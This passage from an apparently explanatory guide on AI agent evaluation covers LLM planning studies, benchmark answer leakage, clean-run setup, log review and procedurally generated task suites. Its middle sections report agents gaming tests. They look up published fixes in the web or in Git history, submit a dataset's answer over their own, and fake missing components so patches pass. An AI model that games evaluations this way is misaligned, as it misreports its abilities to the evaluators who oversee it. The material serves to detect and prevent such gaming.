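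Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't run a planning program. The researchers then replaced all action, fact and object names with random strings and repeated the test. They compared the models with three classical planners, each of which had 30 minutes per task.

| System | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
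|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1's performance collapses completely under renaming, as earlier models' did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its successes. The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves no longer holds if it means that they cannot produce valid plans for new and difficult problems. Other models' collapse under renaming is also not evidence against Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to plan.

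Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best classical planner depends on the choice of domains, and a different mix could have reversed the ranking. Gemini was ahead by 21 tasks in Childsnack, which involves serving sandwiches to children with allergies, and by 15 in Spanner, where the task is to collect tools and tighten nuts. Plans in both domains are repetitive. It was behind by 15 in Rovers, where several planetary vehicles have to share the work, and by 7 in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The models also need far more computing power than the planners, which run on a single processor core and usually finish within seconds.

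### The model recognised some of the disguised domains

Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out which domain it was dealing with despite the random names, as Corrêa and colleagues could see from its reasoning. It identified Sokoban, for example, from the grid and the way one object pushed another. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (a delivery domain) and Floortile (robots painting floor tiles), but never Childsnack, Miconic (an elevator domain), Rovers or Spanner. Once a model has recognised a domain, it can use whatever it has learned about it.

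Corrêa and colleagues argue that recognition does not fully explain the result, because the model lost only seven successes in the four domains it didn't recognise. It also lost seven in the four it did recognise. If recognition had been the main thing limiting the losses from the new names, the model should have lost fewer successes in the domains it recognised.

Recognition may still have helped, even though the losses were equal. The table splits the results for three models into the same two groups of 180 tasks each.

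| Model | Recognised domains: original | Recognised domains: random | Other domains: original | Other domains: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 | 97 | 141 | 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 43 | 132 | 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 12 | 107 | 81 |

GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes in the first group and 17% in the second. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Renaming therefore hurt these two models most in the four domains that Gemini recognised, and Gemini may have avoided a similar loss by recognising them. All three models also solved fewer tasks in the first group with the original names, so names may matter more when problems are harder. Luck also affects the results, because each model attempted each task only once. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with the original ones.

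The model's reasoning also shows why a valid plan for a new instance may involve little search. In Blocksworld, the model often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, a routine that works for any arrangement of blocks. Carrying it out over hundreds of steps requires tracking the blocks accurately, but the model doesn't have to discover a strategy.

In the Google DeepMind study *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) turned Blocksworld problems into abstract puzzles about rewriting a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. In one series, Gemini 3 Pro had to retrieve more and more target blocks, each from its own tower, and stack them. It solved instances with more than 100 targets in the usual form, but in the graph form it began to fail at about 90 and failed consistently after 150. The graph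 form reduced the size of problem it could handle, but it could still handle problems far larger than PlanBench's five blocks.

They then placed two targets in each tower, so that clearing one could affect the other. The success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of instances solved with the shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%. The researchers infer that the model had learned an efficient routine for the simpler layout and used a cruder one when that routine didn't fit. Switching routines is still a valid way to adapt to a changed problem. By these figures, only about a third of the successful plans in the simpler layout were the shortest possible, although the paper elsewhere describes the model's successes as strictly optimal.

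### A model trained on ten domains failed on two others

Good results on new instances can greatly overstate how well a model plans in other domains. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on problems and plans from ten competition domains, using a dataset of 40,000 examples. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new instances from the same domains, but for none of the 500 instances from Rover and Briefcase, two domains left out of its fine-tuning.

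The failed plans were mostly well formed, and relatively few broke an action's preconditions. The model wandered or looped without getting closer to the goal. It had apparently learned to write legal actions in an unfamiliar domain, but not to choose actions that made progress.

Belcamino and colleagues also trained a version of the model on anonymous symbols such as `a_0` and `p_3`, reassigned for every problem. It scored 71.4% on new instances from the ten domains. They used anonymous symbols in both training and testing, so the score measures how well a model learns without stable names, not how well the original model would perform with new ones.

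The gap between the anonymous and original versions also varied widely by domain. In Maintenance, one of the ten domains, the anonymous version scored 0% and the original 98%, while in Blocksworld the anonymous version scored 100% and the original 90%. Each version was trained only once, and the original model's Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% to 90% over three passes through the data. Single-domain results from this experiment are therefore weak evidence about the effect of names.

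The researchers also tried rewarding the model whenever VAL accepted its plan, so it no longer had to imitate a reference plan. The model scored 78.1% on the trained domains and still 0% on the other two.

This study supports a narrower conclusion than "language models memorise domains". The untrained model produced valid plans so rarely that the researchers couldn't start reinforcement learning from it. The trained model may therefore have scored zero because training on ten domains failed to create a general ability, not because it destroyed one. Rovers was also one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's worst domains, though on much larger problems.

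### Renaming by degrees

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B repeatedly on the same 40 Blocksworld problems, each time replacing more of the action and fact names with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B is an open model without the long-reasoning training of o1 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
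| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model never refused to answer. The extra failures came from badly formed actions and actions whose preconditions were not met. Since the shortest plan for each problem stayed the same length, the added difficulty must have come from the words.

The decline looks gradual, unlike the abrupt drop that *Learned or Memorized?* predicts for memorised material, but 40 problems are too few to establish its shape. The total drop, from 27 solved problems to 16, is more reliable than the differences between neighbouring rows. This result covers one model in one domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that it doesn't extend to every language model.

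### Changing the rules with one sentence

Renaming can't show whether a model's choices change when they should. For that, an evaluator has to change the problem itself, as Huang and colleagues did in CoPE (Constrained Planning Environments), a benchmark that adds one sentence to each problem. In the three-block example, the sentence might have one of these effects:

- If all three blocks start on the table, the plan shrinks to two steps: pick up blue and stack it on red.
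- If the goal is to have all three blocks on the table, a different two-step plan works: unstack red and put it down.
- If the yellow block must move immediately after the red one, the agent has to pick up yellow and put it down again, which makes six steps.
- If no stack may be taller than one block, no valid plan exists.

The original four-step plan fails in all four cases. Huang and colleagues tested 100 Blocksworld problems with and without an added sentence, first under the usual names and then with placeholders such as "action1". The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

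| Model | Usual names | Usual names, sentence added | Placeholders | Placeholders, sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 | 59 | 88 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Thinking) | 92 | 48 | 33 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 24 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 10 | 4 |

Renaming alone lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score by 10 points and the added sentence alone lowered it by 39, but the two together lowered it by 73. One explanation is that the model could translate the placeholders back into ordinary Blocksworld and use a familiar strategy, but the extra rule made that strategy fail.

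A second experiment suggests that much of the difficulty may instead lie in understanding what a sentence added to the problem requires. The researchers asked models to write the problem in PDDL and left the planning to a classical planner. Adding the sentence lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score from 97 to 60 with the usual names and from 100 to 31 with placeholders. These drops are about as large as when the model did the planning itself, although here it only had to translate. The sentence can also make a problem longer or impossible, so the scores with and without it don't compare problems of equal difficulty.

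An evaluator could reduce both problems by writing the new rule directly into the action's preconditions and comparing the score with that on an unmodified problem that needs an equally long plan. If the score still fell, misreading the sentence would be a less likely explanation.

### Why the studies reach different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different models. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, using random names eliminated all of GPT-4.1's successes, 41% of DeepSeek-R1's, 26% of GPT-5's and 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A general claim about language models based only on Qwen 2.5-72B or a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B would miss this variation.

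The choice of domain matters almost as much. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names, the number of tasks DeepSeek-R1 solved fell from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld but only from 38 to 34 in Spanner. Huang and colleagues found a similarly large drop on easier Blocksworld problems, from 91% to 24%. Blocksworld is the usual choice for renaming tests, and an evaluator who used only Blocksworld would have greatly overestimated how much DeepSeek-R1 depended on names in some other domains.

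Training is harder to compare. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 to training on problems that require reasoning, which is plausible, but they couldn't test it. Belcamino and colleagues controlled their model's fine-tuning and found that practice on ten domains did not transfer to two others. Outsiders can't run the same check on Gemini 3.1 Pro because they don't know which planning problems Google used in training. Its results could reflect general reasoning, extensive practice with planning domains, or both.

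### What a new instance, vocabulary or domain rules out

Each kind of novelty removes one explanation for a successful plan and leaves others.

| What is new | Explanation it rules out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The model recited a stored plan for this exact problem | It followed a memorised routine for the domain, or relied on familiar names |
| Vocabulary | The model needed the familiar names | It recognised the domain from its structure and followed a known routine |
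| Domain | The model needed prior practice with these particular rules | The rules resemble those of a known domain, or practice with PDDL helped |

In Belcamino and colleagues' work, a model scored 82.9% on new instances but zero when the domain changed, so success on new instances alone proves little about planning. Changing the vocabulary makes the test more demanding, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised half of the disguised domains.

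To make the strongest claim about planning, an evaluator needs new problems from a new domain with unfamiliar rules. That domain must be absent from all of the model's training, including pretraining. Belcamino and colleagues did not include Rover and Briefcase in their fine-tuning, but both domains are public, and Qwen3 may have been trained on them earlier. None of these studies tested a frontier reasoning model on a wholly new domain, so the evidence that such models can plan comes from domains that could have been in their training data.

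### Acting one step at a time

All the tests above ask for a whole plan at once, but an agent usually chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 50 tasks with hidden PDDL models. The tasks come from five domains, three of them standard and two invented by the researchers. In one of the invented domains, the agent assigns hospital patients to beds, and each transfer leaves a dirty bed behind.

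The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. GPT-4o had the best whole-plan result, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks when told to think step by step. All four models did worse when acting one step at a time, where the best result was 40%, also by GPT-4o.

The environment did not force this drop, because an agent could retrieve the full task description in four calls, write a complete plan and then carry it out. The limit on calls left room for every successful whole plan in the study. Instead, the agents committed to actions early and looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. About two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action whose preconditions weren't met.

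Such an action ended the run immediately, whereas in ALFWorld the agent receives an error message and can try again. The researchers acknowledge that a more forgiving rule would favour the step-by-step agents. They also chose models without long-reasoning training, so the gap may be much larger or smaller for newer agents.

The two invented domains were not consistently harder than the three standard ones, so the results don't show that familiarity was a large advantage. But the shortest plans in the invented domains had at most 11 steps, while five of the eight solvable Logistics tasks needed at least 39. Testing the effect of familiarity would require old and new domains that are closer in difficulty.

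Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, so a system that always produced a plan would fail them. The systems recognised that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 came from a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. They declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts.

The reasoning model o1-preview did somewhat better in Valmeekam and colleagues' earlier test, identifying 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems and never calling a solvable one impossible. With random names, it identified only 16% and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Evaluators have to report both rates, since an agent could score perfectly on the impossible tasks by declaring every task impossible.

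## Rule out answers the agent found during the run

The models in Corrêa and colleagues' planning test had no tools, but most agents can run commands and install software, and many can also search the web. These tools make run-time leaks possible, in which the agent finds the answer instead of remembering it or working it out.

Such a run can look like competent research, because developers fixing a bug often read the project's history, search for similar reports and check how newer versions behave. An agent that did this for the Django login issue could find the two-line fix in a later release. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found such runs in its own SWE-bench Verified logs. OpenAI's o3 had looked up newer versions of the code it was meant to repair, either on GitHub or by installing the latest release and reading its source. It passed only two of 498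 tasks this way, but later agents have done it far more often.

### Answers on the web

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that find test answers through web search. The researchers tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if any source's address contained both the benchmark's name and "huggingface", for Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

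All three agents retrieved such a page for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA and 2% to 4% for GPQA. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer instead.

When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam, although that can matter when the leading systems are close. Blocking the site was also more informative than comparing the affected questions with the rest. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the affected questions, which may have been harder, but blocking still lowered one agent's accuracy on them, that of Sonar Deep Research.

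Users must request access to the official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, which contain canary strings. Neither measure helped here, because other people had uploaded public copies, sometimes with the canary removed.

Matching addresses misses copies on other sites and doesn't establish that a page contained the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore checked the content of the pages that an agent called Tongyi Deep Research opened while answering medical questions. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found a page with both the question and the answer for 24% of the questions. Its current answer was right 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% of the time one turn later. Finding only the benchmark's name or the wording of the question gave no consistent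 benefit, so an evaluator should count these cases separately.

### Later commits in the repository

A coding agent may be able to find the answer without using the web. Git, the program most software projects use to track changes, stores each saved change as a "commit" in a hidden folder. An evaluator can recreate Django as it stood before the login fix by telling Git to go back to an earlier commit. This changes the visible files, but the later commits may remain in the hidden folder. An agent that lists the full history can then find the fix and copy it.

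In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified found this flaw in some of its environments. CAISI searched its logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later commits, but never the fix for its task. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that SWE-bench's maintainers removed the future history from the environments and did further clean-up in early 2026. Copies that evaluators had already downloaded, including Jain's, do not have these changes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used leaked solutions through Git history or web search.

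These leaks can also affect training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained by reinforcement learning in environments that still contain future commits can learn to look for them, because doing so earns rewards. The model may then do the same in a test.

### How often agents use these routes

Jain works at Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. He had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web, and in another 9% it took the fix from the Git history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

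Jain then removed the history and restricted the network. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model lost the most. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, so Jain concluded that newer models exploit these leaks more.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found a less regular pattern. They looked for successful runs in which the agent had knowingly used a shortcut, most often by finding the solution in the Git history. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with such a run rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. It was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The runs did not all have the same network access, so the differences may not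 come only from the models. Evaluators have to check each new model, because it may not behave like the last one.

The prompt matters too. Jain saw more attempts to find the fix when the instructions told the agent to keep working without stopping.

### Setting up a clean run

For a benchmark built from old public bugs, an evaluator can close the known routes as follows:

1. Install everything the task needs in advance, then block the network except for the connection to the model. Search tools that run outside the agent's environment have to be switched off separately.
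2. Remove every commit made after the task's starting point. As a check, ask Git for the fixing commit by its identifier, which should fail. Jain's stricter method replaces the whole history with a single commit, but this also removes older commits that a developer could legitimately consult.
3. Look for other traces of the solution. CAISI found that a configuration file had exposed the answer to one hacking challenge. In one of Jain's examples, the installed copy of a program was newer than the bug, so the agent could not reproduce the bug and inferred that someone had already fixed it.
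4. State the rules in the prompt. CAISI realised that it had never told agents not to look up published solutions to its hacking challenges.
5. Apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the environment and grade it there.

The first step helped make the last one necessary. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that could not download a software component made a fake one outside their patch. Their patches passed in the altered environment but failed in a clean copy.

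A common compromise is to block the web but allow package registries, the sites developers install software from. For the Django task, this could leave the answer available, since the agent might download a newer release of Django. To prevent this, the registry would have to offer only versions from before the fix. CAISI decided to run its coding tests entirely offline.

Blocking the address or command that an agent used may not be enough either. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that blocked the recorded shortcut but left the same information available by another route. They recommend replaying the old shortcut, then running the agent again from scratch and reviewing its new successes. At least one run that doesn't use a shortcut should also pass, to show that the repair hasn't made the task impossible.

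### Searching the logs

Even after these precautions, an evaluator should search what the agent typed and what it received. Useful search terms include the benchmark's name, the task's ID, the project's repository URL and commands that list the full Git history. The reference answer is also worth searching for if it is distinctive, but a short answer such as "4" would match too much unrelated text.

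A text search misses paraphrases and doesn't show whether the agent used what it found, so a second language model should read the runs. CAISI found these reviewers much more reliable when they had the intended solution to compare with. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, then checked the flags by hand and refined the instructions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) reports that some reviewers continued the task in the transcript instead of grading the run.

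Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes combining these methods for Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic blocked a list of web addresses, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, checked the flagged ones by hand and marked confirmed cases as wrong. The blocklist covers all of Hugging Face, several homework sites and individual posts on social media, which suggests how widely the questions had spread. An improved review later found three cases the first had missed.

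### Re-scoring the affected tasks

The same card has a March 2026 correction for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require extensive web research. A better review found 11 questions that Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, had answered by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still answered eight of them correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

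For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three newly found cases as wrong without running them again. This takes less compute than rerunning them but can be too harsh, because an agent that found an answer might have solved the task anyway. The table shows how much the choice can affect the score. The middle row is calculated from the published figures.

| Treatment of affected tasks | Opus 4.6 team, BrowseComp | Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro |
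|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Count them as failures | 85.9% | about 32% |
| Run again with the leaks closed | 86.6% | 73.0% |

With 11 affected questions, any of these treatments gives nearly the same score. When most successes are affected, only a new run gives a usable estimate.

If a new run is too expensive, the evaluator can leave out the affected tasks. On BrowseComp this would give 86.7%. But agents may look for answers more often on hard tasks. The remaining tasks would then be easier than the full set, and the score would be too high. To compare several agents, the evaluator should leave out a task for all of them if any one of them found its answer.

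### Telling training from the run

An evaluator can trace where a solution came from by finding where its distinctive details first appear in the trajectory. If the agent read them on a web page or in a commit before using them, it probably got them during the run. If they first appear in its own reasoning, and nothing it had read contained them, it either remembered them or worked them out. For example, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter `edit_only` from Django's release history.

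Finding the answer doesn't prove that the agent needed it. Let q be the share of all tasks that the agent passed after finding the answer, and h the share of those that it would have passed anyway. Closing the leak should then lower the score by

q(1 − h)

For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, q is 0.63 × 0.871, or about 0.55, and the score fell by 0.141. This makes h about 0.74, so the agent could apparently have passed roughly three quarters of these tasks without looking up the fix. Dan and colleagues report a similar figure from an earlier stage of their work. A leading model had passed 351 tasks by copying solutions from GitHub, and it still passed 237 of them (68%) when they blocked the site. The estimate of h is too low if the block also removed legitimate help, such as documentation.

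A high h can reflect memory as well as skill. Wang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. For 60 of them, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leak made little difference to the score. But MedQA has been public for years, and the model may have learned many of the answers in training.

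Even with the leaks closed, a model may have memorised the answers during training. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of SWE-bench Pro V2 with the network blocked and the history removed, but Dan and colleagues note that the public fixes are older than the models. The next step for such a score is to run recall probes. If an agent reproduces in detail the published solution to a task created after its model's training ended, it most likely found the solution during the run.

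### When search is the ability under test

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find information on the web, so an evaluator can't run it offline. Blocking whole sites removes leaked answers but also legitimate sources, and a lower score may mean only that the agent had fewer of them to use.

Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above scores without search. The drop is hard to interpret because the excluded pages may have contained leaked answers, useful new information or both. The filter also relied on each page's recorded date, which was sometimes missing.

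Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. This makes comparisons fairer and lets the evaluator check the documents for answers in advance, but the evaluation no longer tests how well an agent handles the live web. The collection must also be independent of the questions. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA but had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

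For hacking tests, CAISI limits internet access to package installation and a short list of approved sites. It had seen agents use the internet legitimately, such as to read software documentation or look up the factors of large numbers. A test without these resources could underestimate what an agent can do in real use, which is a serious error when the test is meant to detect a dangerous ability.

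## Build a procedurally generated task suite

Blocking the web and deleting later commits stops an agent from finding a published answer during a run, but not from remembering one. An evaluator can prevent both by using tasks that did not exist before the test. Procedural generation produces such tasks with little effort. A program writes each task from a set of parameters and a seed, which is a number that fixes the program's random choices. The evaluator can reproduce a task exactly by reusing its seed, and can usually get a new task by changing the seed.

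### What the generator produces

A generated task for an agent needs a starting state, a goal and a checker:

G(parameters, seed) → (starting state, goal, checker)

In a household game like ALFWorld, the parameters might set the number of rooms and how many items the agent can carry. The seed determines where everything is and which item the agent has to move. The checker tests whether that item is in the right place in the final state of the house.

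Evaluators can share a procedurally generated test without sharing the tasks themselves. PARAMETR-Bench, a 2026 framework, generates physics data-analysis tasks for agents. Its developer proposes that evaluators publish the code version, the seeds, the difficulty setting and the name of the grading model so that anyone can recreate the test.

Reusing a published seed, however, loses the main benefit of generation. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 101 language models on 44 kinds of generated problems, from arithmetic to Sudoku. They estimate that each kind has more than 10^15 possible problems, so even a training set of 10^12 problems would have less than a one in a thousand chance of containing any particular new one. But they used seed 42 in all their experiments and published the generator. A developer could recreate those problems and train on them, deliberately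 or not, so the estimate holds only for seeds nobody has used.

A generator should also move anything whose position an agent could memorise. *WeightBench* (2026) requires agents to find and edit particular parts of a neural network. It regenerates the networks with new seeds and reorders their internal units without changing what they compute, so remembering where a fault was last time doesn't help.

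### 19,000 tasks and one plan

Suppose the household game generates tasks of the form "fetch X from Y and put it in Z", with 50 objects and 20 places. Y and Z have to differ, so there are 50 × 20 × 19 = 19,000 tasks. They all have the same plan:

1. go to Y
2. take X
3. go to Z
4. put X in Z

An agent that has memorised these four lines and can fill in the blanks will solve every task. Adding 50 more objects would double the number of tasks without testing anything new.

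The generator has to vary the rules to make the plans differ. Suppose the agent starts in the hall, where the key is, and must move an apple from the kitchen to the locked study. One parameter sets whether the agent can carry one item or two. Another sets whether the study, once unlocked, stays open or locks again when the agent puts down the key.

| | Study stays open | Study locks when the agent puts down the key |
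|---|---|---|
| Agent can carry two items | Unlock the study and fetch the apple, with or without the key | Unlock the study and keep the key while fetching the apple |
| Agent can carry one item | Unlock the study, put down the key, then fetch the apple | Impossible |

A script that always keeps the key works only when the agent can carry two items, and one that always puts it down works only when the study stays open. If the four kinds of house are equally common, each script solves half the tasks. An agent that works out the effects of its actions can solve three kinds and recognise that the fourth is impossible. But an agent could learn a separate script for each of only four combinations during training, so a real suite needs many more rules that affect one another.

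An evaluator can measure this variety by having a classical planner find the shortest plan for each task, replacing the names in the plans with placeholders, and counting how many different plans remain. The 19,000 fetching tasks would give a count of one. The count can be too high, because two plans that do the same things in a different order count separately. Reporting the share of tasks that the best single script solves is also useful, since a suite could contain hundreds of different plans and still need the same one for 90% of its tasks.

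Published figures usually count instances instead. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) describes DigiWorld, a set of 15 simulated phone apps with over 3.2 million verified configurations. These come from combining 387 task templates, such as sending a given amount of money to a given person, with different details, stored data, colour themes and starting screens. Similarly, BeyondBench's count for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between three pegs, includes versions with different letters for the pegs. There are 15,600 ways to label three pegs with different letters, and none affects how to move the discs.

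Surface variety is still useful for measuring reliability, since an agent that fails because of a new font is unreliable even if it can plan. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on fifteen simple tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, in apps whose appearance and content varied. The average success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 4% to 63% across versions of the apps. In DigiWorld, changing one feature at a time, such as the theme or the stored data, shifted success rates by 9 to 21 percentage points on average.

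### How many levels game-playing agents needed

Before language-model agents existed, reinforcement learning researchers studied how the number of training tasks affects performance on new tasks. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a seed. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new ones. The table gives the percentage of levels completed by agents with two kinds of neural network.

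| Training levels | Simpler network: training levels | Simpler network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both kinds of agent almost always completed the levels they had practised but failed a third of the new ones. With 4,000 levels, the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on practised ones, while the simpler network needed about 16,000. In a maze game, even the deeper network needed about 64,000. The number of levels needed depends on the game and the agent. These agents learned from scratch, so the figures don't carry over to language models.

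Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to a collection of 16 games called Procgen and found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

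Generating more levels can't correct a habit that works in all of them. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to random places and found that trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. With the coin in its usual place, agents could score 98% on new levels without having learned to collect it. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

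A fixed ratio can have the same effect. In another of their games, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Designers should therefore list everything their generator never varies and consider how an agent could exploit each item.

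### Prove that each task has a solution

A poorly designed generator will sometimes produce tasks that can't be solved, such as opening a locked room whose only key is inside. For small formal problems, a solver can detect this by searching every possibility. Srivastava and colleagues use solvers to find all the valid answers to puzzles such as Sudoku, and accept any of them. For some tasks in apps, simple rules may be enough. For example, DigiWorld's software checks that an account holds enough money for the transfer the agent has to make.

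Where an exhaustive search is impractical, the evaluator can test a task by carrying out its intended solution. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) had language models design websites, tasks to do on them, and a solution to each task. Another agent then followed each solution in a real browser, and 934 of the 1,260 tasks passed. Without this check, about a quarter of the tasks would have entered the benchmark with a fault or without a demonstrated solution.

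For *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 attempt each candidate command-line task 16 times and kept the tasks it solved at least once. This removed about half of the candidates. o3 had solved about half of the remaining tasks all 16 times. The method can't distinguish an impossible task from one that is too hard for o3, so it also removes the tasks that would be most useful for testing stronger models.

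A few impossible tasks matter little for an agent that scores 50%, but they matter more for one near the top of the scale. If 1% of the tasks are impossible, the highest possible score is 99%. Some evaluators deliberately include impossible tasks to see whether the agent recognises them. These evaluators need an exhaustive search or a proof to confirm that a task is impossible, because a strong model can fail at a solvable one.

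### Look for shortcuts before testing an agent

Very simple programs, such as one that does nothing, should fail the finished suite. If that program passes a task, the goal was already true at the start, as when the apple begins in the study. Gandhi and colleagues reject tasks whose final tests pass in the starting state, and DigiWorld's software also removes them.

Another program acts at random. The ARC Prize Foundation used one to check the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark in which agents receive no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. The checks include up to a million random moves, which must not complete any level beyond the introductory one.

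A third program replays a successful run without looking at the screen, much like the Brute in the Atari games. D'Oro and colleagues recorded successful runs by a frontier model on three benchmarks and replayed them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | Frontier model | Blind replay |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks) | 32.7 | 41.5 |
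| DigiWorld (generated phone tasks) | 45.7 | 6.9 |

In OSWorld and MobileWorld, each task always starts in the same state. The replay can beat the model it copies because it needs only one success from several attempts. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, this is 83%. In DigiWorld, the replay succeeded only on simple navigation, such as opening the contact list, where the correct button never moves.

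However, blind replay is a poor proxy for a memorised routine, because it would fail almost all of the 19,000 fetching tasks, while the four-line script with blanks would solve every one. An evaluator should write such scripts for the most common plans and publish their scores alongside the agents'.

The agent may also find the answer inside the environment. WebForge's websites run entirely from files in the browser, so Yuan and colleagues encrypt the data and plant false codes. If the agent can run commands, the evaluator has to keep it from accessing the generator's code and the seed, which it could use to generate the answer.

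An agent with a programming tool can also write a solver. This is a sensible way to do the task, but the score then measures the agent with its tools, and the model alone may plan much worse. Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.8% without tools.

### Check the difficulty levels on real agents

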